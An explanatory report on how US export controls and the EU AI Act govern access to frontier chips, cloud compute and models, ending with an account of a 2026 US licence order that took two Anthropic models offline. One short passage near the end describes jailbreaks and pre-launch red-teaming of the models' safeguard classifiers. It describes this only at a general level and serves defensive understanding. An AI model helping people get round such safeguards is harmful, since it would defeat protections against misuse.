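# US Export Controls, EU AI Regulation and Who May Use Frontier Computing Power

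## How does frontier computing power reach Europe, and how does US law follow it there?

Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced chips that developers need to train or run the most capable AI models. American companies design most of these chips and own most of the clouds through which Europeans rent them. A European business that depends on them therefore has to deal with both US export controls and EU law. The main US controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The main EU laws are the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for AI systems and models according to the risk they pose, and the EU's rules on personal data.

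US officials use export controls to keep certain technology away from certain people, mostly for national security reasons. How far those controls extend into Europe depends on how the computing power gets there.

### Three ways to get frontier compute

A European company can buy the chips and run them in its own building. It can also rent time on somebody else's chips through a cloud service, whose machines may be in Frankfurt or Virginia. Or it can send questions to a finished model through a website or a programming interface. The developer then keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine its output, and the customer gets only the answers. Renters and model users both have remote access, which means they use a chip or a model over a network without receiving the chip, the code or the weights.

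Those who own their chips are the hardest to cut off, because a server already in Germany keeps running even if BIS forbids further shipments or the designer declines to sell. The owner is still partly within reach of US law, because the EAR also forbid anyone to use or service an item while knowing that its delivery broke the rules. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which concerns chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese and some other companies, tells bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing what they have "until further notice". This wording suggests that BIS believes it could order them to stop.

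A cloud customer depends on the provider, which can close an account in minutes, and on whichever government can give the provider orders. For an American provider, that is the US government. US officials have much less power over a European provider that owns a data centre of Nvidia machines, though they still have some control over the machines and the next delivery.

Model users are in the weakest position. The developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, or a government with power over either can end the service, leaving the customer with nothing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences before any foreign person could access Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government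 users in allied countries lost access without warning.

### How much of it is American

Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts the European cloud market at €61 billion in 2024, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding 70% of it. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. In ITPro's *US companies dominate the European cloud market*, Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, attributes this to scale. He says that the market rewards huge, sustained investments, that no European company has come close to making them, and that the five leaders are all American.

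These figures cover all cloud services, not just AI, and probably understate Europe's dependence on the United States for frontier compute. A European provider needs American-designed chips to offer the most capable hardware, so a customer who moves frontier computing work from Amazon to Deutsche Telekom still relies on chips subject to the EAR.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the world's computing power used to build and run frontier systems, which leaves about a tenth for Europe and everyone else. They do not give separate figures for the two countries, but the American share is probably much larger, given how hard Chinese companies work to rent American chips. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the big Chinese cloud companies will double their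 leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

### Export control from the beginning

The EAR attach to an item, which may be a physical product, software or "technology", meaning the know-how for developing, making or using something. An American-made item stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes and however often it changes hands. A Dutch firm that buys a used American server from a Belgian one therefore has duties under US regulations when it resells the server, even if it has never dealt with an American.

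Most trade in items subject to the EAR needs no licence. Where a licence is required, the transaction is forbidden unless BIS has approved it or an exception applies. Whether a licence is required depends on the item's number in the Commerce Control List, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The most powerful AI chips come under number 3A090.

Several kinds of event can trigger a licence requirement. An export is the sending of an item out of the United States. A reexport is the movement of an item from one foreign country to another, such as from Germany to Kazakhstan. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item does not move. A German company makes one when it sells its servers to a neighbouring business. A deemed export happens inside the United States, when a company releases controlled technology or source code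 to a foreign national. The law treats the release as an export to that person's own country. Showing controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California therefore counts as an export to China, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident.

The controls require permission in advance because a later penalty does not bring the item back, and once a chip is running in a military laboratory, the harm BIS wanted to prevent has already begun. The exporter makes the first assessment by classifying the item and finding out who the customer is and what they want it for. Deliberately avoiding the facts does not excuse the exporter, because under the EAR "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness of a high probability that it is true.

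BIS pays attention to users and uses because the same chip can model proteins for a hospital or simulate a warhead, and the agency can learn little about the danger from the chip's technical description. It relies mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to list foreign persons and end uses that threaten US national security and foreign policy, and to restrict any controlled item going to them, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out.

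That notice is also a typical example of how quickly the rules can change. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on certain listed entities to their affiliates, which would have covered European subsidiaries that had never been listed themselves. In November 2025 it suspended the extension for a year, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The statute allows BIS to make such changes without prior notice or public comment, so a European compliance department may learn of a change on the day it takes effect.

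### One chip from California to Frankfurt

American companies design most frontier chips, but factories in Taiwan produce them. Two rules bring foreign-made items like these under the EAR.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin parts make up more than 25% of its value. For a few embargoed destinations, including Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. A part counts as controlled only if sending it by itself to the same destination would need a licence. A German machine worth €1 million with €200,000 of controlled American parts, or 20% of its value, would therefore be subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran but not if shipped to most other countries. For some sensitive items BIS has set the limit at zero, so a single American component makes the product subject to the EAR.

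The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the maker used certain US technology or software to produce it, or produced it in a plant whose essential equipment was made using such technology. The rule sets no minimum percentage of US content, so it can cover an item that contains none.

Engineers in California design the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI data centres and send the design files to a factory in Taiwan, which is an export of technology. The factory etches the circuits with machines, some of which are American or rely on American know-how. The finished chip has hardly any American parts, so its US content would be small under a de minimis calculation, but it is subject to the EAR as soon as it is made because it is the direct product of US technology. The direct product rule for advanced chips applies whatever the destination. BIS kept that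 worldwide scope when it revised the chip rules in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip foundries and packaging firms extra procedures for checking what they are making. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the controlled data-centre class, and it can rebut this presumption in only a few ways.

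The Nvidia chip can be classified by its total processing performance (TPP), without any presumption. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of a little over 15,800. The main threshold that BIS set in October 2023 is 4,800.

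The chip then travels from Taiwan to a data centre in Frankfurt. US law treats this as a reexport, even though the chip has never been in the United States. If the buyer is an ordinary German company, the seller needs no licence, since Germany is not among the destinations for which BIS requires one. If the buyer is the Frankfurt subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen, the seller needs a licence despite the buyer's German address.

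BIS can control a chip's resale and use for its whole working life, even in a country where the agency has no jurisdiction in the ordinary sense. Suppose the German company replaces its machines after three years and sells the old ones to a dealer. If the dealer is in Munich, the sale is an in-country transfer and probably needs no licence, but the seller has to know who will end up with the machines. A sale to Thailand is a reexport and generally needs a licence, because Thailand is one of five countries that BIS added to the list in November 2026 for fear that chips would be diverted from them to China. If the company keeps the machines but puts them to a different use, that can also count as an in-country transfer.

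### The chip controls since 2022

The controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS added a second round in October 2023 and said that both rounds aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and make its own. From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply such chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In December 2024 BIS added eight entries to the control list, covering items such as high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, and extended the EAR to more foreign-made items, according to Covington's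 *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 BIS introduced the foundry procedures and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it announced four months later it would not enforce. Because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 headquarters requirement, some exporters wondered whether that requirement had lapsed with it. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the requirement remained in force, and that exporters need a licence to send these chips to a foreign subsidiary of a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever outside the United States the subsidiary is located.

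### Why remote use did not count as an export

Everything described so far involves someone receiving something, but a cloud customer receives no chip. For most of the cloud's history, BIS therefore concluded that renting out computing power was outside its remit, and it said so in three advisory opinions, which are letters to companies that had asked.

In the first, dated 13 January 2009, BIS (2009) considered a provider that let customers store data or run programs on its machines. The agency concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter of any results the customer took away.

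BIS does, however, treat it as an export when a provider sends customers controlled software or non-public manuals so that they can use the service. It also requires an American provider to get a licence for any service, including cloud computing, that the provider knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The Treasury, which runs US financial sanctions, may also forbid a service that BIS does not object to.

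The second letter, the BIS advisory opinion "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" of 11 January 2011, deals with the provider's own staff. Cloud companies employ foreign nationals to maintain systems on which customers may keep controlled technology. BIS thought the companies did not need deemed-export licences for these administrators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains that the provider is not the exporter of the customers' material, so it makes no deemed export when its administrators maintain the machines. The exemption covers only the customers' content, and an administrator who sees other controlled technology may still need a licence, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

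BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the argument to software. A company wanted to let customers run applications on its servers without downloading them. As BIS described it, a foreign user sends data to a US server, which processes it and returns the result. The program stays on the server, so "there is no export of software", though some technology might be transferred in the process. BIS accepted that certain foreign governments could therefore use, on a US server, encryption software that the company would have needed a licence to send them.

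These letters may be of limited use as guidance today. They give the agency's reading of its own regulations on the facts that one company described, and the 2009 letter ends with a warning that different facts may lead to different obligations. The facts have since changed. In 2009 the computing power was a neutral commodity, and the concern was what might leak through it. With frontier AI, BIS wants to withhold the computing power itself, and a developer who rents ten thousand chips for three months can train much the same model as one who owns them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between renting and owning. According to Rogelberg, he also called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and denied that it was a loophole.

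The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes part of the gap. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for the export, reexport or in-country transfer of chips by someone who knows that a data centre will use them to serve certain customers. Logging in to the chips does not itself require a licence. That would explain why Chinese companies may go on renting chips that stay in the United States, since those chips are never exported. Rogelberg reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips runs through US data centres. ByteDance accounts for most of that, with the equivalent of some 60,000 of Nvidia's best chips, though the estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000.

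### The Remote Access Security Act

Several members of Congress want to give BIS direct power over remote use. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would amend the 2018 statute, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers but, the sponsors argue, does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarizes the bill as defining remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. "Foreign person" includes German companies as well as Chinese ones. With this power, BIS could control remote use even when no chip moves, and the advisory opinions would lose most of their importance.

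The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, which has had a Senate version since 17 December 2025. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor that version, according to the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy".

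Any of this would most likely become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every December. On 3 December 2026 the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The House's final version contains three: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) does not list the Remote Access Security Act with them. Senator Jim Banks said that export legislation by McCormick, the Senate bill's lead sponsor, was also "baked into" the defence bill, but he did not name that legislation in the remarks reported in Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). As of 9 December 2026, the Remote Access Security Act has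 passed one chamber but is not law, and its inclusion in the defence bill is unconfirmed.

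## Does EU law ever decide who may use frontier computing power?

EU law seldom decides who may use frontier computing power, and hardly ever on the basis of who the user is. The AI Act regulates what companies build and sell, and what their customers do with it. It contains no list of countries or persons to whom a provider may not sell, and a Chinese student in Berlin may use a chatbot on the same terms as a German student. EU law can still limit access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to have a model taken off the EU market for everyone. The EU also has its own export controls, which let national authorities decide who outside the Union may receive certain goods, software and technology.

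### Duties that follow the risk

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or model and offers it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses a system in its work. A bank that scores loan applicants with a program it bought is a deployer, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The EU AI Act's requirements depend on the harm a system could cause. The European Commission describes four classes of risk in its answers to companies' questions. The Act bans systems with an unacceptable risk, such as those that read employees' emotions for purposes other than medicine or safety. High-risk systems, which can include those for border control and law enforcement, need risk management, logs, suitable data and human oversight before they go on sale. Users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and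 deepfakes need a label. The Act sets no requirements for the remaining systems, which the Commission estimated at 85% of all AI systems when it was preparing the law.

Some of the bans single out a type of user. Employers may not use AI in some ways that hospitals may, and the police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. But these rules govern what the user does with the system, and they apply equally to French and American employers.

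Computing power does not by itself create obligations under the EU AI Act. A company can install ten thousand chips in a Frankfurt data centre and have no obligations under the Act until somebody trains or runs a model on them. A recruiter's program can be classed as high-risk even if it runs on a laptop.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A model like GPT-6 becomes a system like ChatGPT when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

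Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers must also give information to businesses that build on the model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are among the most capable.

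Those are the general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 55*, in an annotated edition of the Act, reproduces the definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models that has a significant effect on the EU market because of their reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

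Since nobody can measure that directly, Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A single H100 running at its theoretical full speed would need about 320 years to perform that many. Ten thousand would need twelve days, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A developer that rents ten thousand H100s for three months can therefore easily pass the threshold, and has the full set of duties if it then offers the model in Europe.

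BIS and the EU both use computing power as a rough proxy for danger, but BIS's TPP threshold measures how fast a chip can work, while the EU's threshold measures how much computation went into training one model. BIS's threshold therefore applies before anyone has trained anything. Under the EU's model rules, the company that rented out the chips has no obligations, whoever the customer was.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, still expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a way to choose which models to look at. He also doubts that "cumulative compute used for training" captures capabilities that come from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. The power to designate partly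 answers that objection, provided the AI Office notices the model in time.

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risks.

If the classification stands, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from attack. American officials would probably support this last duty, because stealing a model's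 weights evades US export controls as well as European safety rules.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Among other precautions, the Code suggests opening a model to vetted users first and to others later. This is about as close as the AI Act comes to selecting users. The provider does the selecting, and its reason must be the harm the model could cause if misused. Excluding people by nationality would be poorly suited to reducing that risk. The provider's checks must also comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

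### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission alone supervises these models, mostly through its AI Office, and could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's powers increase in severity through *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* of the Act. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false answers. The Commission first used this power on 1 September 2026, by sending questions to more than 30 AI providers. A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to Stan (2026)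 in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. This access can match or exceed "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. For an American developer, handing over the weights might count as an export.

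Article 93 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the Commission its power over access. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its general duties, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A model provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

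The wording does not require the Commission to evaluate a model or try a milder measure before it seeks a recall. In practice, the Commission will probably talk to the provider first. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. If the Commission insists on a recall, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can comply by blocking its European customers. It is hard to see how a recall could work for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

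This could all take months. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. There must be a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. The legal basis looks weak, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it arrange the details of evaluations and fining proceedings. A provider facing such an order would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Parliament and the member states never granted.

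The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wants to go further. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she called for pacing the development of frontier models. The Commission's powers under Article 93 would help her only indirectly, because they can keep a model from being sold in Europe but cannot stop an American company from training it in the United States.

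### How a recall differs from a US licence

A European customer might lose access to the same model under either regime, but US and EU officials would need very different grounds. BIS can refuse a licence for a safe product because of who owns the customer or what the customer may do for a foreign army, whereas the Commission must identify a breach of the Act or a risk from the model.

EU and US rules would also affect different people. If the Commission had a model recalled, an American living in Paris would lose access to it along with the French, but a German living in Chicago would not. A US licence requirement for foreign persons would apply to the German, unless she was a US permanent resident, but not to the American.

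The Commission addresses its decision to the provider. Customers may lose the service, but the decision places no duties on them, and they do not breach it by continuing to use what they already have. The US Export Administration Regulations, by contrast, bind anyone who ships, resells or knowingly misuses a controlled item, including a German dealer in second-hand servers.

Regulatory delay holds up sales under US export controls but not under EU AI rules. Where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence, the seller must wait for approval, so an application that is pending for six months has the effect of a six-month ban. A provider can launch a general-purpose AI model in the EU without anyone's approval, so the model stays on sale if the Commission is slow to act.

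Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file under a duty of confidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, although each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. An applicant for a US licence gets much less procedural protection. BIS tells the applicant of an intended refusal and lets it respond, and after a refusal the applicant can appeal to a senior official in the same department.

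The EU and the United States differ most in how companies can challenge decisions in court. A provider can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul a Commission decision, and if the decision imposes a fine, the judges may cancel, reduce or increase it. In the United States, companies usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from that law's provisions on judicial review. Companies are left mostly with claims that BIS exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

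European providers therefore have more protection from a mistaken order, but the Commission acts more slowly. If it had wanted to cut off a dangerous model in June 2026, it could not have done so in a day, as the Commerce Department did.

### Foreign providers and military users

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are established in the Union or in a third country such as the United States, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. For AI systems, the Act can apply even when only the output reaches Europe. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a credit score that a company produces in Lagos and a European lender relies on.

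Both regimes therefore reach companies on other continents. US jurisdiction follows the chip wherever it goes, but a foreign company can avoid the EU rules by not doing business in the EU. Some providers do stay away, so EU rules can determine who uses a model without any official having decided it. For example, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images as well as text, released in 2024, excluded people and companies based in the EU, and Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation.

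The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. *Recital 24* explains it partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells the same system to a defence ministry and to the public still has duties under the Act towards everyone else. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that it is hard to tell national security, which is outside the Act, from public security, which may be inside it. This uncertainty will probably affect police technology more than frontier models.

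This division of powers helps explain why the AI Act differs so much from the EAR. The Union could regulate AI as a product in its single market, but it had no general mandate to decide which foreigners endanger Germany or France.

Freshfields notes that the Act also does not cover research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The Commission therefore has little power over a laboratory's unreleased models, although the duty to notify can arise during training.

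### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, is an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Systems in sensitive areas such as employment now have until 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The regulation also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children.

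The Omnibus gave frontier developers no such reprieve. It left unchanged the articles on which models carry systemic risk and what their providers must do (51 to 55), the Commission's powers over those providers (88 to 94) and the fines they face (101). In the chapter on models, it changed only the rules on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal force, and must publish its view of whether the code is adequate.

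The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over these companies. When the same company or group makes both a model and a system built on it, the Office is now the sole supervisor of the system too, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, Stan reports, so the Office supervises ChatGPT on both grounds.

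The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms when investigating such systems, and it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply. It has no comparable right of entry for models, so it could search an American developer's Dublin office because of a chatbot but would have to ask in writing about the underlying model.

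### Europe's own export controls

The EU controls exports as well as product safety. Its Dual-Use Regulation, (EU) 2021/821, requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Most of the list comes from international arrangements whose members include European countries and, in many cases, the United States. An exporter may also need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or an authority tells it, that the item is meant for weapons of mass destruction or, in countries under an arms embargo, for military use. For surveillance technology, the grounds for requiring a licence include internal repression and serious violations of human rights, so the Regulation is closer to the AI Act's concerns than most export law is.

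Member states grant export licences under common EU rules. A German exporter, for example, applies to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. Each national authority weighs its own country's foreign and security policy, so two authorities may judge similar customers differently, although one must consult the other before approving a deal that the other has recently refused. All but the most sensitive items can be traded freely within the EU, so the Regulation does not stop a company in Lyon from using chips that a company in Munich may use.

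Member states can also control exports of items not on the common list, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands did so in 2023 for some of the chipmaking machines of ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography equipment every maker of frontier chips needs. Control over exports of these machines is probably Europe's strongest hold over frontier compute, though it is several steps removed from the people who use it.

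The EU list covers certain integrated circuits and powerful computers, and in September 2025 the Commission added more advanced computing circuits, quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. But an item's American classification does not determine its European one. The EU's long-standing entry for computers uses "adjusted peak performance", which counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind physicists need to simulate explosions or the weather. AI developers mostly use much shorter numbers, so a machine that is excellent for AI can score modestly on this measure. The American measure, TPP, also counts calculations on shorter numbers.

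A German company that sells its old AI servers to Thailand may therefore need a German licence as well as the American one, depending on the servers' performance scores and how the buyer plans to use them.

EU export law is unclear on cloud services. Under the Regulation, a company exports controlled software or technology when it sends it abroad electronically or makes it available electronically to someone outside the EU. A provider that lets a customer in Shenzhen download a controlled program is therefore an exporter. A customer who only rents processing time receives neither software nor technology, so the provider probably needs no licence. BIS reasoned similarly in 2009. The European definitions contain no equivalent of the American remote-access rule of November 2026, so EU export law could allow a provider in Frankfurt to serve a customer whom US law requires it to turn away.

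Even this reading may not hold in all 27 member states. AmCham EU's *Enhancing clarity on export controls in cloud computing* (2025) says it is unclear how the Regulation applies to cloud computing and that countries may come to interpret it very differently. AmCham EU represents American companies in Europe, which want guidance that makes their business easier, but the complaint is plausible because each national authority applies definitions that fit rented computing power badly.

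### The two regimes compared

The table compares the EAR with the AI Act's rules, mainly those for general-purpose models. The Dual-Use Regulation resembles the EAR in its object, trigger and timing, but national authorities apply it and national law sets the penalties.

| | US export controls (EAR) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Chips and other goods, software and technology | AI systems and general-purpose models |
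| Trigger | An export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export, if the item, destination, user or use calls for a licence | An offer on the EU market, or use there; extra duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Person bound | Anyone who supplies the item or knowingly deals with it unlawfully, in any country | Mainly the provider, wherever it is; also the deployer of a system |
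| Timing | Permission before the transaction | No approval before a model's launch; continuing duties, with intervention usually afterwards |
| Sanction | Loss of export privileges; civil fines of up to twice the deal's value, or a fixed sum if higher; prison for wilful violations | For model providers, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
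| Review | Appeal within the Commerce Department; narrow access to the courts | Court of Justice of the European Union, which can annul decisions and change fines |

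## What happened when Washington barred foreign users from two Anthropic models?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic switched both off that evening, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market. The department dropped the requirement after 18 days, but lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot's answer to a foreigner is an export.

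### A voluntary review, then a launch

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", with the help of classified tests of its hacking ability. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The agencies had until 1 August to design the review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic therefore had no finished procedure to follow when it launched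 in June.

Trump also specified in the executive order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. That clause limits only what the section itself authorises, so the Commerce Department kept whatever powers it had under other laws. The licence requirement that followed was therefore compatible with the order's wording, though few developers could have expected it after reading that clause.

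Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

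The safeguards matter because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had also warned that someone would probably find one eventually.

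### What the letter required

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. The Commerce Department kept it confidential, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main passage. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it, and Anthropic had to apply through the agency's ordinary online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export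 Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

These regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The letter therefore covered users such as a Dutch hospital or a Canadian student in Boston, as well as many of Anthropic's own researchers. Lutnick named every destination as well as every foreign person, so the wording seems to cover even an American who logged in from Paris.

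Americans at home also lost access, although the order did not bar them, because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

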